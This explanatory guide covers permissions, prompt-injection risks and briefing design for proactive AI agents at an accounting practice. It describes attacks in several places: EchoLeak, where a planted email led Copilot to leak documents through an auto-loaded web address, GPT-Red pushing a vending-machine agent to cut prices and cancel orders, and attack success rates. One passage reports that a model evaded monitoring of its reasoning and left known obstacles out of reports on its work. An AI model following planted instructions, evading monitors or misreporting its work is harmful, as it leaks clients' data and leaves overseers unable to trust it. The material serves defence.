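Most connectors rely on OAuth, a standard for giving a program limited access to an account without giving it the password. When the accountant connects the practice's mailbox, her browser opens the mail provider's own page, where she signs in. The page lists the scopes the connector requests, which are named permissions such as reading or sending mail. If she agrees, the provider issues an access token, a string of characters that works as a temporary key. The connector attaches the token to every request, and the provider refuses any request outside the agreed scopes. A hostile email can't widen these permissions, because the provider's check doesn't involve the language model.

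An access token often expires after about an hour. But the connector usually also receives a refresh token, which it can exchange for new access tokens until someone cancels the connection or it reaches the provider's limit. A connection made for one afternoon's work can therefore last for months.

Scopes differ between providers. Microsoft has separate permissions for writing mail and sending it, so the practice can let the agent write drafts and rely on Microsoft to block it from sending them. Gmail's scope for creating drafts also allows sending, so a practice that uses Gmail has to rely on the connector to leave out the sending tool. Mail scopes also tend to cover the entire mailbox, including old messages unrelated to the agent's work. For files, Google offers a narrower scope that covers only those the app created or the user opened with it.

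### Duration and identity

People can give an agent permission for longer than they intend. Engadget's *Don't let the adorable AI agents fool you* describes how Matt Robb, who makes videos about technology, asked the agent Muse to sell some things on Facebook Marketplace. Muse wrote a template message that included his home address, and Robb chose "allow always" instead of "allow one time". He thought Muse would check with him again before sharing the address, but it sent the message to everyone who made an offer, as his choice permitted.

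The agent also needs an account to act under. If it uses the accountant's own login, it can reach everything she can, and the mail provider's records may show her opening a folder that the agent opened. With a separate account, like one for a temporary worker, the practice can grant less access and see afterwards who did what. OpenAI plans to give each dot its own email address, so that a user can copy it into a conversation about scheduling. The other people in the conversation would then also see that the dot was included.

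Anyone who takes over a user's account with the agent's maker can also use the agent's connections to other accounts and data. Financial Express' *ChatGPT, Codex now allows password-less login* describes an optional setting that replaces the ChatGPT password with passkeys (which use a fingerprint or face scan) or physical security keys. The user must register at least two, and the setting removes recovery by email or text message. OpenAI can't help anyone who loses both their keys and their recovery codes, so a small office should keep a spare key somewhere safe.

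### Passwords, cloud computers and payment wallets

Many websites have no connector, and an agent can use them only by signing in as a person would. Typing a password into the chat would put it in the model's context, where it could turn up in a later output. A credential store avoids this. MacRumors' *1Password for Claude Lets AI Log In Without Seeing Your Passwords* (2026) describes one example, the password manager 1Password. When Claude reaches a login page, 1Password shows the user which login Claude is requesting and why. If the user approves, 1Password fills in the login directly and then checks that the page hasn't exposed it. The model receives confirmation that the login worked, but not the password.

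1Password markets the same arrangement for Muse and dots. Meta claims that Muse can use stored credentials without seeing them, and The Indian Express reports that Duet never directly sees passwords or sign-in tokens. 1Password limits Claude's access to the current task, while a dot stays signed in to a website until the session expires, according to Xcelcor's *ChatGPT dots can now sign in to websites for you* (2026). The user approves the login once rather than at each visit, and can end the session early by clearing the cookies in the dot's browser.

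Hiding a password from an agent doesn't limit what the agent can do after it signs in. Android Authority's *You can now let Claude handle your passwords* (2026) treats what the agent can do once signed in as a separate question for the user, and this question is the more important one for agents that act unprompted. An agent signed in to a payroll website could change a salary without learning the password. OpenAI requires users to take over for the most sensitive steps, such as changing a password or transferring money, but entering a wrong salary might not count as one of them.

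Dots, Muse and Duet browse on virtual machines in the cloud, so a malicious download would land there and not on the accountant's laptop. Installing software that links the two weakens this isolation. Jason Aten, a columnist for *Inc.*, found that Muse could read all his text messages after he installed its Mac app, although he believed he had denied access. A Meta executive replied that users have to opt in to message syncing. Engadget quotes Aten's response that a system shouldn't surprise people this way even if they did click something. A virtual machine also doesn't protect mail and files that the agent reaches through connectors, because the user deliberately gave the agent access to them.

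Payment wallets apply the idea behind credential stores to card numbers. ChatGPT Wallet hides the card details from both the dot and the shop. Muse pays with a single-use card from Link, a wallet run by the payments company Stripe, so a shop that stores the number can't charge it again. Duet can pay through Link or through Shop Pay, the wallet of the e-commerce company Shopify. But a wallet covers only the purchases that go through it. Tom's Guide notes that a dot can also make approved purchases with a card the user has saved on a shop's website. Read-only access is safer when an agent only needs to see financial information. MacRumors reports that the personal finance feature Anthropic added to Claude in November reads bank and card accounts but can't move funds.

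### Memory and training

Disconnecting an app from a dot prevents new access but doesn't delete the information the dot has already kept, according to Tom's Guide. Users also can't view or delete individual dot memories. Xcelcor reports that turning off memory in ChatGPT stops ChatGPT and the dot from sharing memories but doesn't erase the dot's own. By contrast, users can edit or delete Claude's memory entries individually.

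This difference could determine which product the practice buys. If a dot remembers the wrong year-end for the café, the accountant can correct it in conversation but can't inspect the entry to confirm the change. If a client leaves and asks the practice to delete her data, the practice can't show that a dot no longer holds any of it.

The data an agent can access may also be used to train future models. On personal ChatGPT plans, the "Improve the model for everyone" setting applies to a dot's actions and to data from connected apps, so leaving it on could put clients' letters into training data. Help Net Security's *OpenAI previews privacy-focused system for detecting AI misuse* (2026) reports that OpenAI doesn't train on enterprise customers' data unless they opt in. An accountant who tries a dot on real client mail through her personal plan may therefore be working under weaker terms than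 her firm would accept.

### Three abilities that are dangerous together

People grant all the permissions described so far on the assumption that the agent will work for its user. Prompt injection can make the agent follow an outsider's instructions instead. OpenAI compares it to phishing, except that the attacker targets the agent rather than the person.

In June 2025 the software developer Simon Willison used the term "lethal trifecta" for the combination of access to private data, exposure to text that an outsider could have written, and a way to send data out. An attacker needs all three to steal data, because the attack works by planting instructions in the outside text that tell the agent to send the private data out. A mailbox connector that can send mail provides all three by itself, because the mailbox holds private messages and anybody can write to it.

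The ways an agent can leak data can be hard to spot. In June 2025 the security firm Aim Security disclosed EchoLeak (CVE-2025-32711), a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, which answers employees' questions using their company's mail and documents. An outsider only had to send an email containing instructions for Copilot. If an employee later asked about a related subject, Copilot could retrieve that email together with confidential documents, follow the instructions, and put confidential information in a web address that the software loaded automatically, without the employee clicking on anything. Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers and knew of no customers harmed by attackers. Copilot didn't need permission to send mail for this to work, so taking away an agent's sending tool is not enough if it can still load web pages or images.

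Meta introduced a design rule called the "Agents Rule of Two" in October 2025. Under the rule, an agent should have no more than two of these properties within one session: it processes untrustworthy input, it has access to private data or sensitive systems, and it can change things or communicate externally. An agent that needs all three should work under supervision, such as having a human approve its actions.

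Meta's rule is broader than Willison's trifecta because it covers changes as well as leaks. But Willison objected that an agent with only two of the rule's properties can still do harm if it reads outside text and can change things, even without access to private data. OpenAI later produced an example when its attack model, GPT-Red, targeted an AI agent that ran a vending machine in the company's office. Help Net Security's *GPT-Red beat human red teamers on a prompt injection test* (2026) reports that GPT-Red got the agent to cut the price of one item to $0.50 and cancel another customer's order. Memory creates another gap in the rule, because an agent can save a sentence from a hostile email as a note, and a later session can load that note without any sign that an outsider wrote it.

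### Defences and what each leaves open

OpenAI and Anthropic both use more than one defence against prompt injection, and OpenAI has acknowledged that the problem may never disappear completely, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI admits prompt injection may never be fully solved*. Fox News' *OpenAI admits AI browsers face unsolvable prompt attacks* reports that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre gave a similar warning in December 2025. Labelling the café owner's email as untrusted doesn't remove the risk, because the model still has to read the email to answer it.

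**Model training** teaches the model to ignore such instructions. OpenAI trains GPT-Red alongside the models it attacks. GPT-Red earns a reward when an attack works, and the defending models earn one when they resist and still finish their original task. Without the second condition, a model could earn the reward by refusing to read email. Training works best against attacks like those the trainers have found. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other institutions adapted their attacks to 12 published defences. The attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences, although the original evaluations of most defences had found success rates near zero.

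**Monitoring** adds a second system that checks what the agent reads or does. Digital Trends' *Amazon just kicked Meta’s AI shopper out of the digital mall* reports that Muse has a monitoring agent, Sentinel, that must approve anything Muse sends online. Duet has a filter meant to stop it from sharing card or government ID numbers. The filter allows other sensitive details, such as health or financial information, only on the user's explicit instruction. Blocking ID numbers could get in the way of legitimate work at the practice, where tax forms routinely contain them.

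Filters that look for attacks in incoming text usually miss fully developed ones, according to OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026). The most effective attacks now resemble the lies that fraudsters tell people. To recognise a false request for a client's papers, for example, a filter would need to know what the client and the accountant had really agreed.

Other monitors read the agent's written reasoning, so they depend on the reasoning being informative. thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* quotes OpenAI's finding that, in some tests, GPT-6.2 Astra evaded this kind of monitoring better than GPT-6 Astra. It was also more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting its work. These results concern a model's own misbehaviour, not prompt injection, but they are a reason for monitors to check actions as well as reasoning.

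**Restricted modes** remove some of the agent's abilities. OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* recommends browsing while logged out when a task doesn't need an account. A dot can also ask before it opens each new website, and OpenAI advises against choosing "Always allow" instead. OpenAI puts a warning label on some network features because the industry hasn't fully addressed their risks, according to its *Elevated Risk labels*. Its standard warranties don't cover these features.

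In the same advice, OpenAI warns against broad instructions such as "review my emails and take whatever action is needed", because they make it easier for hidden text to mislead the model. That instruction is close to a description of what a proactive agent is meant to do. To follow the advice, the practice would have to replace the general instruction with a list of specific jobs and give up some of the unprompted help that makers advertise.

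OpenAI also tries to limit the harm an attack can do if it succeeds. A shop might let its customer-service staff give refunds but cap the amount, because it expects customers to deceive them sometimes. OpenAI applies the same idea in ChatGPT with a tool named Safe Url, which looks for web requests that would send information from the conversation to a third party. It then blocks the request or asks the user to confirm it. This protects against leaks but not against false statements in a draft.

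**Separating instructions from data** is the most thorough safeguard. *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025), by researchers at Google, Google DeepMind and ETH Zurich, proposes a design named CaMeL. One model sees only the user's request and writes a short program to carry it out. A second model, which has no tools, extracts the details the program needs from untrusted text. An interpreter runs the program, tracks where each piece of data came from, and checks the data against security rules before every action.

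Suppose the accountant asks for a draft telling the café owner which statements are missing. The first model writes the steps before anything reads the café owner's email: list the statements on file, compare them with the twelve months, and draft a reply to the address in the client list. The steps are already set, so a hostile sentence in the email can't add one that opens another client's folder. In the researchers' tests, CaMeL completed 77% of tasks with provable security, compared with 84% for a system without the defence.

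CaMeL has two limits that matter for proactive agents. An attacker can still supply false data within the permitted steps, such as a wrong bank account number. CaMeL also needs a trusted request to plan from, but when an agent infers from an email that something needs doing, the plan comes from the untrusted email. The practice can separate the plan from the email again by writing the possible plans itself, for example one for missing papers and one for appointment requests, and using the email only to select one. An attacker could then trigger the wrong plan but not create a new one.

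### How often attacks succeed

Published rates vary widely with the test. In tests where attacks arrived through outside content, GPT-Red succeeded against OpenAI's GPT-5.1 in 84% of scenarios. The newer GPT-5.6 Sol failed on only 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct attacks and scored above 97% on several tests with attacks hidden in web pages and developer tools. OpenAI uses GPT-Red's attacks in training, so the 0.05% shows resistance to a familiar attacker. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports that attacks on GPT-5.6 succeeded more often through tools and outside content than directly. The practice's agent mostly faces indirect attacks, so the failure rate of under 3% on the hidden-attack tests is more relevant. GPT-5.6 Sol is older than the model that dots launched with, so these results are only a rough guide to current products.

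These are percentages of attacks, not all messages. Suppose the practice receives 25,000 emails a year, 25 of which contain an attack (both numbers are invented). If each attack independently has a 0.05% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds during the year is 1 − 0.9995^25, or about 1.2%. If each has a 3% chance, it is 53%. An attacker who sends a hundred different attempts has a 4.9% chance of succeeding at least once at the lower rate and a 95% chance at the higher one.

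Attempts aren't fully independent, however. Anthropic's November 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4.5 reported success rates of 4.7% after one attempt, 33.6% after ten and 63% after a hundred on a test of strong attacks. If attempts were independent, the rate would have been 38% after ten and 99% after a hundred, so some targets resisted everything the attacker tried. The model is over a year old and its rates are out of date, but the pattern shows why a single-attempt rate is a poor guide to a persistent attacker's chances.

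The overlap between attempts helps one practice but adds to the risk across many practices. A message that works on one agent will probably work on others with the same model and a similar setup, whereas a fraudster who deceives one bookkeeper has to start again with the next. Sending the message to a million mailboxes costs little, and even a 0.05% success rate would produce about 500 successful attacks.

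### People and websites that have not agreed

When the accountant lets an agent read her mail, it can also read messages from the café owner, who never agreed to that. Those messages may mention the café owner's income, her health or a dispute with an employee, who hasn't agreed either. OpenAI is also working on letting dots take notes in meetings, which would raise the same problem for everyone in the room.

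Under EU and UK data-protection law, the practice remains responsible for personal data it passes to an AI company, and must have a contract limiting what the company does with it. In the United States, a tax preparer who discloses a client's return information without consent may be committing a crime, although the law makes exceptions. The practice should tell clients in its engagement letter which company's agent reads their mail and why. It should also offer to handle a client's mail without the agent, which works only if a program can block the agent from that client's messages.

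Employers also have a claim over work accounts. An employee who connects a work mailbox to a personal agent passes on the firm's data without its consent, which is why many organisations let only administrators approve new connectors. Staff may also find an agent in their workplace that they didn't choose, because dots are on by default in ChatGPT Enterprise. Slack's *ChatGPT Agents*, the listing for an OpenAI app that works in Slack, states that workspace administrators control how long the app keeps data, with a minimum of 90 days. An employee who regrets telling the agent something may therefore be unable to decide when it is deleted.

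Websites can refuse agents too. *Amazon blocks Meta’s Muse AI assistant in new standoff over agentic shopping* (Bishop, 2026) reported on 20 September that Amazon had blocked Muse after asking Meta to exclude Amazon's site. According to Engadget's *Amazon bars Meta's Muse AI from shopping on its site*, people who tried to shop there with Muse saw a message that an unauthorised agent violated the conditions of use that Amazon's customers had agreed to. Amazon objected that Muse didn't identify itself, appeared to store customers' credentials, and could open their account pages and order histories. Meta says Muse can't see passwords or payment methods.

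Meta's answer deals with only part of the complaint, because Muse could handle every password safely and still browse a shop without revealing that it is an agent. Amazon has a commercial interest in the dispute because it offers its own shopping agents, but it says that its tool for buying from other sites identifies itself and lets brands opt out. TechSpot's *Amazon is blocking Meta's shopping AI agent* (2026) reports that Amazon also plans to block agents from Google and OpenAI. Digital Trends notes that a recent court ruling weakened Amazon's case under federal anti-hacking law, but that Amazon could still sue over its terms of service.

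A user who approves a login therefore can't assume that the website accepts it. If a supplier's site blocks the agent halfway through an order, staff have to find out how much of the order the agent completed. A tax authority or bank may also forbid customers from sharing their logins, and if the practice shares them anyway, it could lose access that it needs for all 200 clients.

### Permissions for the accounting practice

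The practice gives the agent its own account and uses a business subscription that excludes the practice's data from training. It applies the Rule of Two by splitting the work into separate runs. Runs that read client mail can open client papers, but they can't send mail or load web pages. Another run can search the web for changes in tax guidance, but it has no access to client data and passes its findings to a person, not to the agent's memory. The briefing arrives as plain text, without images or links that load automatically, because the EchoLeak attack used such content to extract data.

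When the agent drafts a reply, a program looks up the sender in the client list and opens only that client's folder. It also takes the reply address from the list, not from the email. Even if an attacker forges the café owner's address, the draft can contain only her papers and can go only to her. The restriction also means that the agent will never find the March statement that a colleague scanned into another client's folder. The practice accepts this because sending a client someone else's tax return is much worse than the embarrassment of asking her for a paper she has already handed in.

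| Account or data | What the agent may do | How the practice enforces it | How long access lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared client mailbox | Read messages and write drafts; a person sends them | Separate account with no permission to send | Until the next quarterly review |
| Staff members' own mailboxes | Nothing | No connector | None |
| Calendar | Read | Read-only scope | Until the next quarterly review |
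| Client folders | Read the folder of the client it is answering | A program selects the folder by client number | One run |
| List of deadlines and papers received | Read entries for all clients; suggest corrections | Read-only scope; suggestions go into the briefing | Until the next quarterly review |
| Public websites | Search for tax guidance | Separate run with no client data and no logins | One run |
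| Tax authority, bank and payroll websites | Nothing | No saved logins | None |
| Payments | Nothing | No wallet or saved card | None |
| Memory | Keep year-ends and contact preferences, with the source and date of each | A file that staff can read and edit; no ID numbers and no text copied from emails | Until staff delete the entry or the client leaves |

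## Setting up unprompted work and the daily briefing

Once the accounting practice has settled what the agent can access, it has to decide what starts each run and which findings to report to staff. A letter from the tax authority may sit unread for a day if the agent checks too rarely, and staff will stop reading its reports if it includes too much.

### Choosing a trigger

The four kinds of trigger differ in how long a finding can wait, what the runs cost and what tends to go wrong.

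| Trigger | Longest wait | What determines the cost | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set time | Until the next run, which is three days for a weekday briefing over a weekend | The number of runs, known in advance | Information goes out of date between runs |
| Event | Usually short | The amount of traffic | The condition is too narrow or too wide |
| Periodic check | One interval | The number of checks, including those that find nothing | A change that reverses between two checks goes unseen |
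| Agent's inference | Depends on the run in which it happens | How much the agent chooses to read | Work that nobody wanted |

Tasks triggered by events start with the shortest wait. According to OpenAI's *Scheduled tasks in ChatGPT*, a task can start when a Gmail message arrives, when somebody posts in a Slack channel, or when there is activity on a proposed software change on the code-sharing site GitHub. A user can limit a Gmail trigger to certain senders or subjects. But if the practice lists the café owner's business address and she writes from her private one, the task won't start, and staff get no sign that it should have. In Slack, somebody has to add ChatGPT to every channel it should follow. If they forget one, posts there won't start the task, and staff again get no sign.

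OpenAI allows 30 event-triggered runs an hour and 720 a day across all of a user's tasks, and may group several events into one run. If the practice received about 100 emails on a working day (an invented number), it would stay well within the daily limit, but 40 emails in the hour before a filing deadline would exceed the hourly limit unless ChatGPT grouped them.

An event trigger also can't respond to something that fails to happen. If a client forgets to send a bank statement, no email arrives to start a run. To notice the missing statement, the agent has to run on a schedule and compare the documents on file with the list of deadlines.

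An agent that checks for new information more often can respond sooner, but it uses more computation. Anthropic has Duet check accounts only every few hours. Engadget's *Claude Duet is Anthropic's answer to Meta Muse and OpenAI Dots* quotes the company's reason, which is that nonstop checking would use up a subscriber's limits much faster. If the interval is four hours, an email waits two hours on average and four at most, and the agent makes six checks a day. Halving the interval halves the wait and doubles the number of checks. One demonstration program for desktop computers checked every 15 seconds by default, or 5,760 times a day, and called a language model each time even if it then stayed silent. ChatGPT's scheduled tasks can also use up a subscriber's allowance without posting anything.

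The cost of inference is harder to predict because the agent decides how much to investigate. When a dot has no assigned task, it researches in the background through its owner's connected apps. The Indian Express reports that a dot can't then send messages, change anything in an app, or control the browser or computer. A wrong guess therefore wastes computing and perhaps the reader's time, but can't directly change a client's records. *Dots opens up* (Ortiz, 2026) reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company first limited dots to its Pro plan partly because they need so much computing. OpenAI credited better efficiency when it extended them to the cheaper Plus plan in December.

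Any of these arrangements can also stop without anyone noticing. A ChatGPT task may pause if its chat is archived, the user has been inactive, or an action needs approval. OpenAI's *Connected apps in ChatGPT* says that when an event-triggered task needs approval, it waits until the user reviews the action. To staff, a paused task looks the same as a day with nothing to report, so the practice has the agent deliver a briefing every weekday at 7 a.m., even if it contains only the number of messages checked. The practice also adds an event trigger for mail from the tax authority and leaves inference off until staff have seen how the simpler triggers perform.

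### When to act without being asked

After a trigger starts a run, the agent still has to decide whether a finding is worth interrupting the user. Eric Horvitz, a Microsoft researcher, gave a rule for this in *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (1999). His program LookOut read the user's email, estimated the probability that the user wanted to arrange a meeting, and used that estimate to decide whether to stay silent, offer help, or schedule the appointment itself.

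In its simplest form, the rule uses three quantities: the probability p that the user wants help, the benefit B of acting when they do, and the loss C from acting when they don't. The expected value of acting is pB − (1 − p)C, and staying silent has a value of zero. Acting is therefore better than staying silent when p is greater than C/(C + B).

Suppose a wrong interruption wastes 2 minutes of an accountant's time and a right one saves her 5 (both numbers are invented). Interrupting her is then worthwhile only when p, the probability that the agent is right, is above 2/7, or about 0.29. Interrupting saves her 1.5 minutes on average when p is 0.5 and loses her 0.6 minutes when p is 0.2. The threshold rises quickly when the agent does more than show her a note. If it sends an email by itself and a wrong one takes two hours to put right, the same 5-minute saving justifies acting only when p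 is above 0.96.

Asking first is useful between these extremes. Suppose the accountant takes half a minute to read and answer a question, and gets the full benefit if she wants the help. The expected value of asking is then 5p − 0.5 minutes, so asking is better than staying silent when p is above 0.10. Acting straight away is better than asking only when the expected time lost to a wrong action, 2(1 − p), is less than half a minute, which means p must be above 0.75. The agent should therefore stay silent below 0.10, ask between 0.10 and 0.75, and act above 0.75. If a question took her more than about 1.4 minutes, asking would not be the best choice at any value of p.

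An interruption may take up much more than two minutes. Shamsi Iqbal and Horvitz, in *Disruption and Recovery of Computing Tasks* (2007), recorded the computer use of 27 people over two weeks. After an alert, people spent nearly 10 minutes on what they had switched to, and another 10 to 15 before they returned to focused work on the task they had left. Some of that time went on useful work such as answering the message, so not all of it was lost. But if a wrong alert wastes even 10 minutes, the threshold for an alert that would save 5 minutes rises to 0.67.

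The same finding takes far less of the accountant's time as a line in a morning briefing. If the line takes 10 seconds to read, the formula gives a threshold of only about 3%. An agent that followed this literally could fill the briefing with some 30 useless lines for every useful one, and the accountant would soon begin to skim. The simple formula doesn't account for the way each extra line makes her less likely to notice the others. The practice can deal with this by limiting the briefing to ten items, so that a new item has to replace a weaker one.

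The rule also assumes that the agent's probabilities are right. Staff can check this by marking each interruption as wanted or unwanted. With the invented figures of 2 and 5 minutes, an agent whose interruptions are wanted less than 29% of the time wastes more of the accountant's time than it saves, whatever probabilities it reports.

### Whether agents can find problems and choose the moment

*Beyond Reactivity* (Pasternak, Rajagopal and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models could find a problem that nobody had pointed out. Its benchmark, PROBE, contains 1,000 office cases. The team took 235 outlines of working people from LinkedIn profiles and had a language model invent the rest, including each person's colleagues, documents and difficulties. A typical case has 79 emails, calendar entries and other documents, and evidence of a single problem is often spread over several of them. The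 model has to find the relevant documents, name the problem, and choose the one action out of about 25 that solves it, with the right details, such as who should get a reminder.

OpenAI's GPT-5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 tied for the best score for choosing the action, at 0.40 out of 1. A correct action with some details missing earns half marks, so they may have completely solved fewer than 40% of cases. GPT-5 found 59% of the relevant documents and Claude Opus 4.1 found 41%.

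These models had all the documents in their context. Three agent programs that had to look documents up with search tools scored between 0.05 and 0.11. They ran on GPT-5-mini, which had scored close to GPT-5 when given all the documents. The practice's agent will also have to search, because years of correspondence with 200 clients won't fit into a model's context.

Three people with degrees in mathematics or computer science also tried the task, on cases cut to about a hundredth of their original length by removing all the irrelevant documents. They averaged 0.67 for choosing the action, so the task isn't trivial even without those documents. The tested models date from 2025, and newer ones would probably do better. Every PROBE case contains a problem, so an agent that raised a false alarm whenever there was no problem could still get a perfect score.

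In *Do Proactive Agents Need an LLM to Decide When to Act?*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a model much smaller than a large language model (LLM) to follow a person's activity on a desktop computer as a network of events, files, programs and web pages. After each event, the smaller model estimates the probability that help is appropriate and ranks the relevant files and pages. An LLM writes a suggestion only if the probability is at least 0.5. The benchmark they used takes false alarms into account. The activity came from recordings, and a judge model scored the suggestions in place of a user.

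The team measured precision (the share of suggestions that the judge considered right) and recall (the share of occasions for help that the agent caught). Qwen3-8B, a small open model, started with 99% recall but only 15% precision because it offered help almost constantly. Putting the small controller in front of it raised its precision to 57% and hardly changed its recall. Claude Sonnet 4.6 instead missed occasions for help, and with the controller its recall rose from 71% to above 97%. A combined measure of precision and recall improved for all 14 language models tested, by 16.7 points on average.

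Better timing explains only a small part of that improvement. When the team kept the ranked files and the prompt but had the language model respond to every event, the combined measure fell by only 3.2 points. The stronger reason to use the small model is that it is fast and can run on an ordinary laptop. It takes about 11 milliseconds per event, roughly four to seven times faster than the two quickest methods that use a language model. The practice could copy the idea with a simple program that passes on only mail from clients and the tax authority. But the practice shouldn't expect the same precision, because help was appropriate at most events in the training data, and most office email needs no action.

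In *ProAgentBench*, Tang and colleagues (2026) collected more than 500 hours of real people's computer sessions and tested whether models could predict when a person would want help and what kind. Models trained on these recordings did substantially better than models trained on artificial data, which is a reason to be cautious about PROBE, where a language model wrote all the documents. But even real recordings can't show how someone would have reacted to an interruption that never happened.

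### How people react to unprompted help

Studies with live users have mostly involved programmers. In *Assistance or Disruption?*, Pu, Lazaro and colleagues (2025) had 18 programmers use three versions of a coding assistant. The first only answered prompts, the second also offered unprompted help, and the third did both while showing where the assistant was working and what it was doing. Unprompted help made the programmers more efficient than prompting alone but also disrupted them. Showing the assistant's activity reduced the disruption.

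*Developer Interaction Patterns with Proactive AI* (Kuo, Sergeyuk and colleagues, 2026) followed 15 professional developers for five working days, during which their usual programming software made 229 unprompted suggestions about the quality of their code. The developers engaged with 52% of the suggestions that came just after they had saved finished work to the shared code. They dismissed 62% of those that came mid-task, for instance just after they had rejected an edit. If a wrong interruption wastes 2 minutes and a right one saves 5, suggestions at both kinds of moment pass Horvitz's threshold. If each wastes or saves 5 minutes, the threshold is 0.5 and only the suggestions after finished work are worth making. For an accountant, a comparable moment might be just after she has sent a letter.

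Both groups were small and neither worked on client correspondence, so the percentages may not hold for that work. The effect of timing agrees with Horvitz's experience with LookOut, which waited before offering help and waited longer after a long message so that the user had time to read it.

Anthropic designed Claude Tag, its agent for Slack channels, to favor silence. *Claude Tag now reads even more of the room* gives the principle that "an annoying agent is worse than an unhelpful one". Taken literally, this makes C larger than B and puts the threshold for speaking above 0.5. Anthropic grades the agent's choices on how useful a comment is, how confident the agent is in it, and whether somebody else in the channel is better placed to answer. These are design aims and don't show whether users find the agent annoying.

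The history of ChatGPT Pulse gives some indirect evidence. OpenAI launched these daily personalised updates for Pro subscribers in September 2025, aiming to offer them to everyone. In June 2026 it announced that it would close Pulse within 14 days and move users to scheduled tasks. Elad (2026), in *ChatGPT Can Now Automate Tasks and Send Smart Alerts*, quotes OpenAI's explanation that unprompted help works best when it is personal, leads to action, and can be steered by the user. OpenAI also cited strong interest in tasks that users set up themselves. The explanation doesn't include figures for how many people ignored Pulse or turned it off, so it doesn't prove that users found it annoying. OpenAI also continued with unprompted work, releasing dots three months later.

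Scheduled tasks can also appear without the user requesting them. Connecting a bank account to ChatGPT's finance feature may create a weekly update, and OpenAI explains on its help page why users received it and how to delete it.

ChatGPT may pause recurring tasks that a user has stopped interacting with. This is sensible for an unwanted news digest, but it is dangerous for deadline warnings because the practice might stop receiving them if nobody opens the briefing during a busy fortnight. One member of staff should therefore be responsible for opening the briefing each day and checking after every holiday that the task is still active.

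### How a briefing is made and where it goes wrong

A briefing gathers many small findings into one planned interruption. Pulse did its research overnight, using memory, past chats and the user's feedback. It could also use Gmail and Google Calendar, but VentureBeat reported that these connections were off by default. Adam Fry, the product's lead, told Platformer that Pulse does work in the background and then curates it into a daily set of updates. Google's *Help boost your daily productivity with CC* (2025) introduced an experimental agent that reads Gmail, Calendar, Drive and the web, and emails a summary each morning. Duet's daily briefing lists action items from the user's connected apps.

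Such a briefing involves gathering material, removing duplicates, ranking what remains, writing it up, linking each item to its source, and proposing actions. Each stage tends to fail in a different way.

An agent gathering material for a briefing can leave items out, and these errors are the hardest to notice because nothing on the page shows that something is missing. Some omissions follow from the choice of sources. *Turn your voice into action with new productivity features in Gemini Live* (Joshi, 2026) describes Google's Daily Brief as combining updates from Gmail and Calendar. A deadline that exists only in a spreadsheet could therefore be left out. Other omissions come from careless instructions. An agent told to read "yesterday's mail" will skip Saturday's messages when it runs on Monday. *Your Daily Briefing Scheduled Task* (University of Maryland, 2026), a prompt from a training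 course for the university's managers, tells ChatGPT to state which data it couldn't reach. A program can also print at the top of the briefing how many messages have arrived since the last one and how many of them the agent opened. If 112 arrived and the agent opened 80, the reader knows that it didn't open the other 32.

When the agent removes duplicates, it may keep an old version of an item and lose the new one. For example, the café owner might email on Monday to ask for an appointment, then cancel the request on Tuesday under a different subject line. If Wednesday's briefing still lists the appointment, it is out of date. The reader can notice this if each item shows the date of the latest message behind it and if she can compare the item with the previous day's. Pulse made this comparison difficult because each edition disappeared after a day unless the user saved it as a chat. The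 agent can also make the opposite mistake and merge two separate matters that look alike, such as questions about a client's two businesses. An item that names one client but cites two reference numbers is worth checking.

When an agent ranks items, it can misjudge their urgency, a weakness that Anthropic has acknowledged in Duet. A supplier may write "URGENT" above an advertisement, while a client politely forwards a letter from the tax authority that needs an answer by Thursday. The Maryland prompt includes explicit rules that list the most important senders and subjects, move newsletters down, and sort important email into messages that need a reply today, messages to know about today, and messages to follow up within the week. The practice can add a rule that every item must include its due date and the reason for its position, so that a reader can quickly question a reason such as "the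 sender wrote URGENT". Ranking the 200 clients by their risk of missing a deadline is a separate problem that also needs records of past filings.

When writing the briefing, a model may join two true statements with an invented connection. For example, the café owner has not sent a statement and has complained about her last bill. The briefing might report that she is withholding the statement because of the bill, and an accountant who believes this will begin the next phone call badly. When a sentence uses "because", "so" or "after", the reader should check that a source supports the connection as well as the separate facts, and treat the connection as a guess if none does. The practice can also tell the agent to put separate facts in separate sentences.

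Source links make these checks possible, so readers want them. When Fidji Simo, then OpenAI's head of applications, announced Pulse in *A new paradigm of proactive, steerable AI*, one of the few commenters on her post asked whether users would see where its information came from. The typical error at this stage is a link to a real message that doesn't support the sentence beside it. A model that writes the links itself may also invent one. The practice's program therefore attaches the reference number of each message the agent opened, and the accountant looks up two or three items a day, starting with any she would act on.

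The last stage turns findings into proposals. CC, for example, prepares email drafts and calendar links. A model may describe a problem correctly and still propose the wrong response. In PROBE, the smaller model GPT-4.1-mini identified the problem about as well as GPT-5 did, but its score for choosing the action was half as high. Someone reviewing a proposal to send the café owner a reminder might approve it, forgetting that the practice sent one yesterday. The practice therefore wants each proposal to show who would receive the message and when anyone last contacted that person.

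Users can correct CC by replying to its email. This helps with errors they can see, such as wrong urgency or an unsuitable proposal, but not with omissions, because users don't know what is missing.

### Testing a briefing for omissions

To find omissions, somebody has to compare the briefings with the full inbox. The practice chooses an ordinary week and lets the agent write its five briefings as usual. An accountant then reads every message that arrived and marks those that somebody needed to see in the next briefing. She must do this before reading the briefings, because a message will look less important to her once she knows the agent left it out. At 20 seconds each, 500 emails take nearly three hours.

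In a hypothetical week, she marks 40 emails as important, and the briefings mention 50, including 34 of her 40. Recall is 34 out of 40, or 85%, and precision is 34 out of 50, or 68%. One week gives only a rough estimate of recall, because 34 out of 40 is compatible with a true recall anywhere from about 71% to 93%.

Checking only a random sample of the 450 emails that the briefings left out would be quicker but unreliable. Only six of them were important, so a sample of 50 would contain none of them about half the time. The practice would then conclude that the briefing was complete when it was missing more than one important email a day. A better shortcut for later weeks is to search the omitted mail for words such as "penalty", "deadline" and "tax authority", and to read every match.

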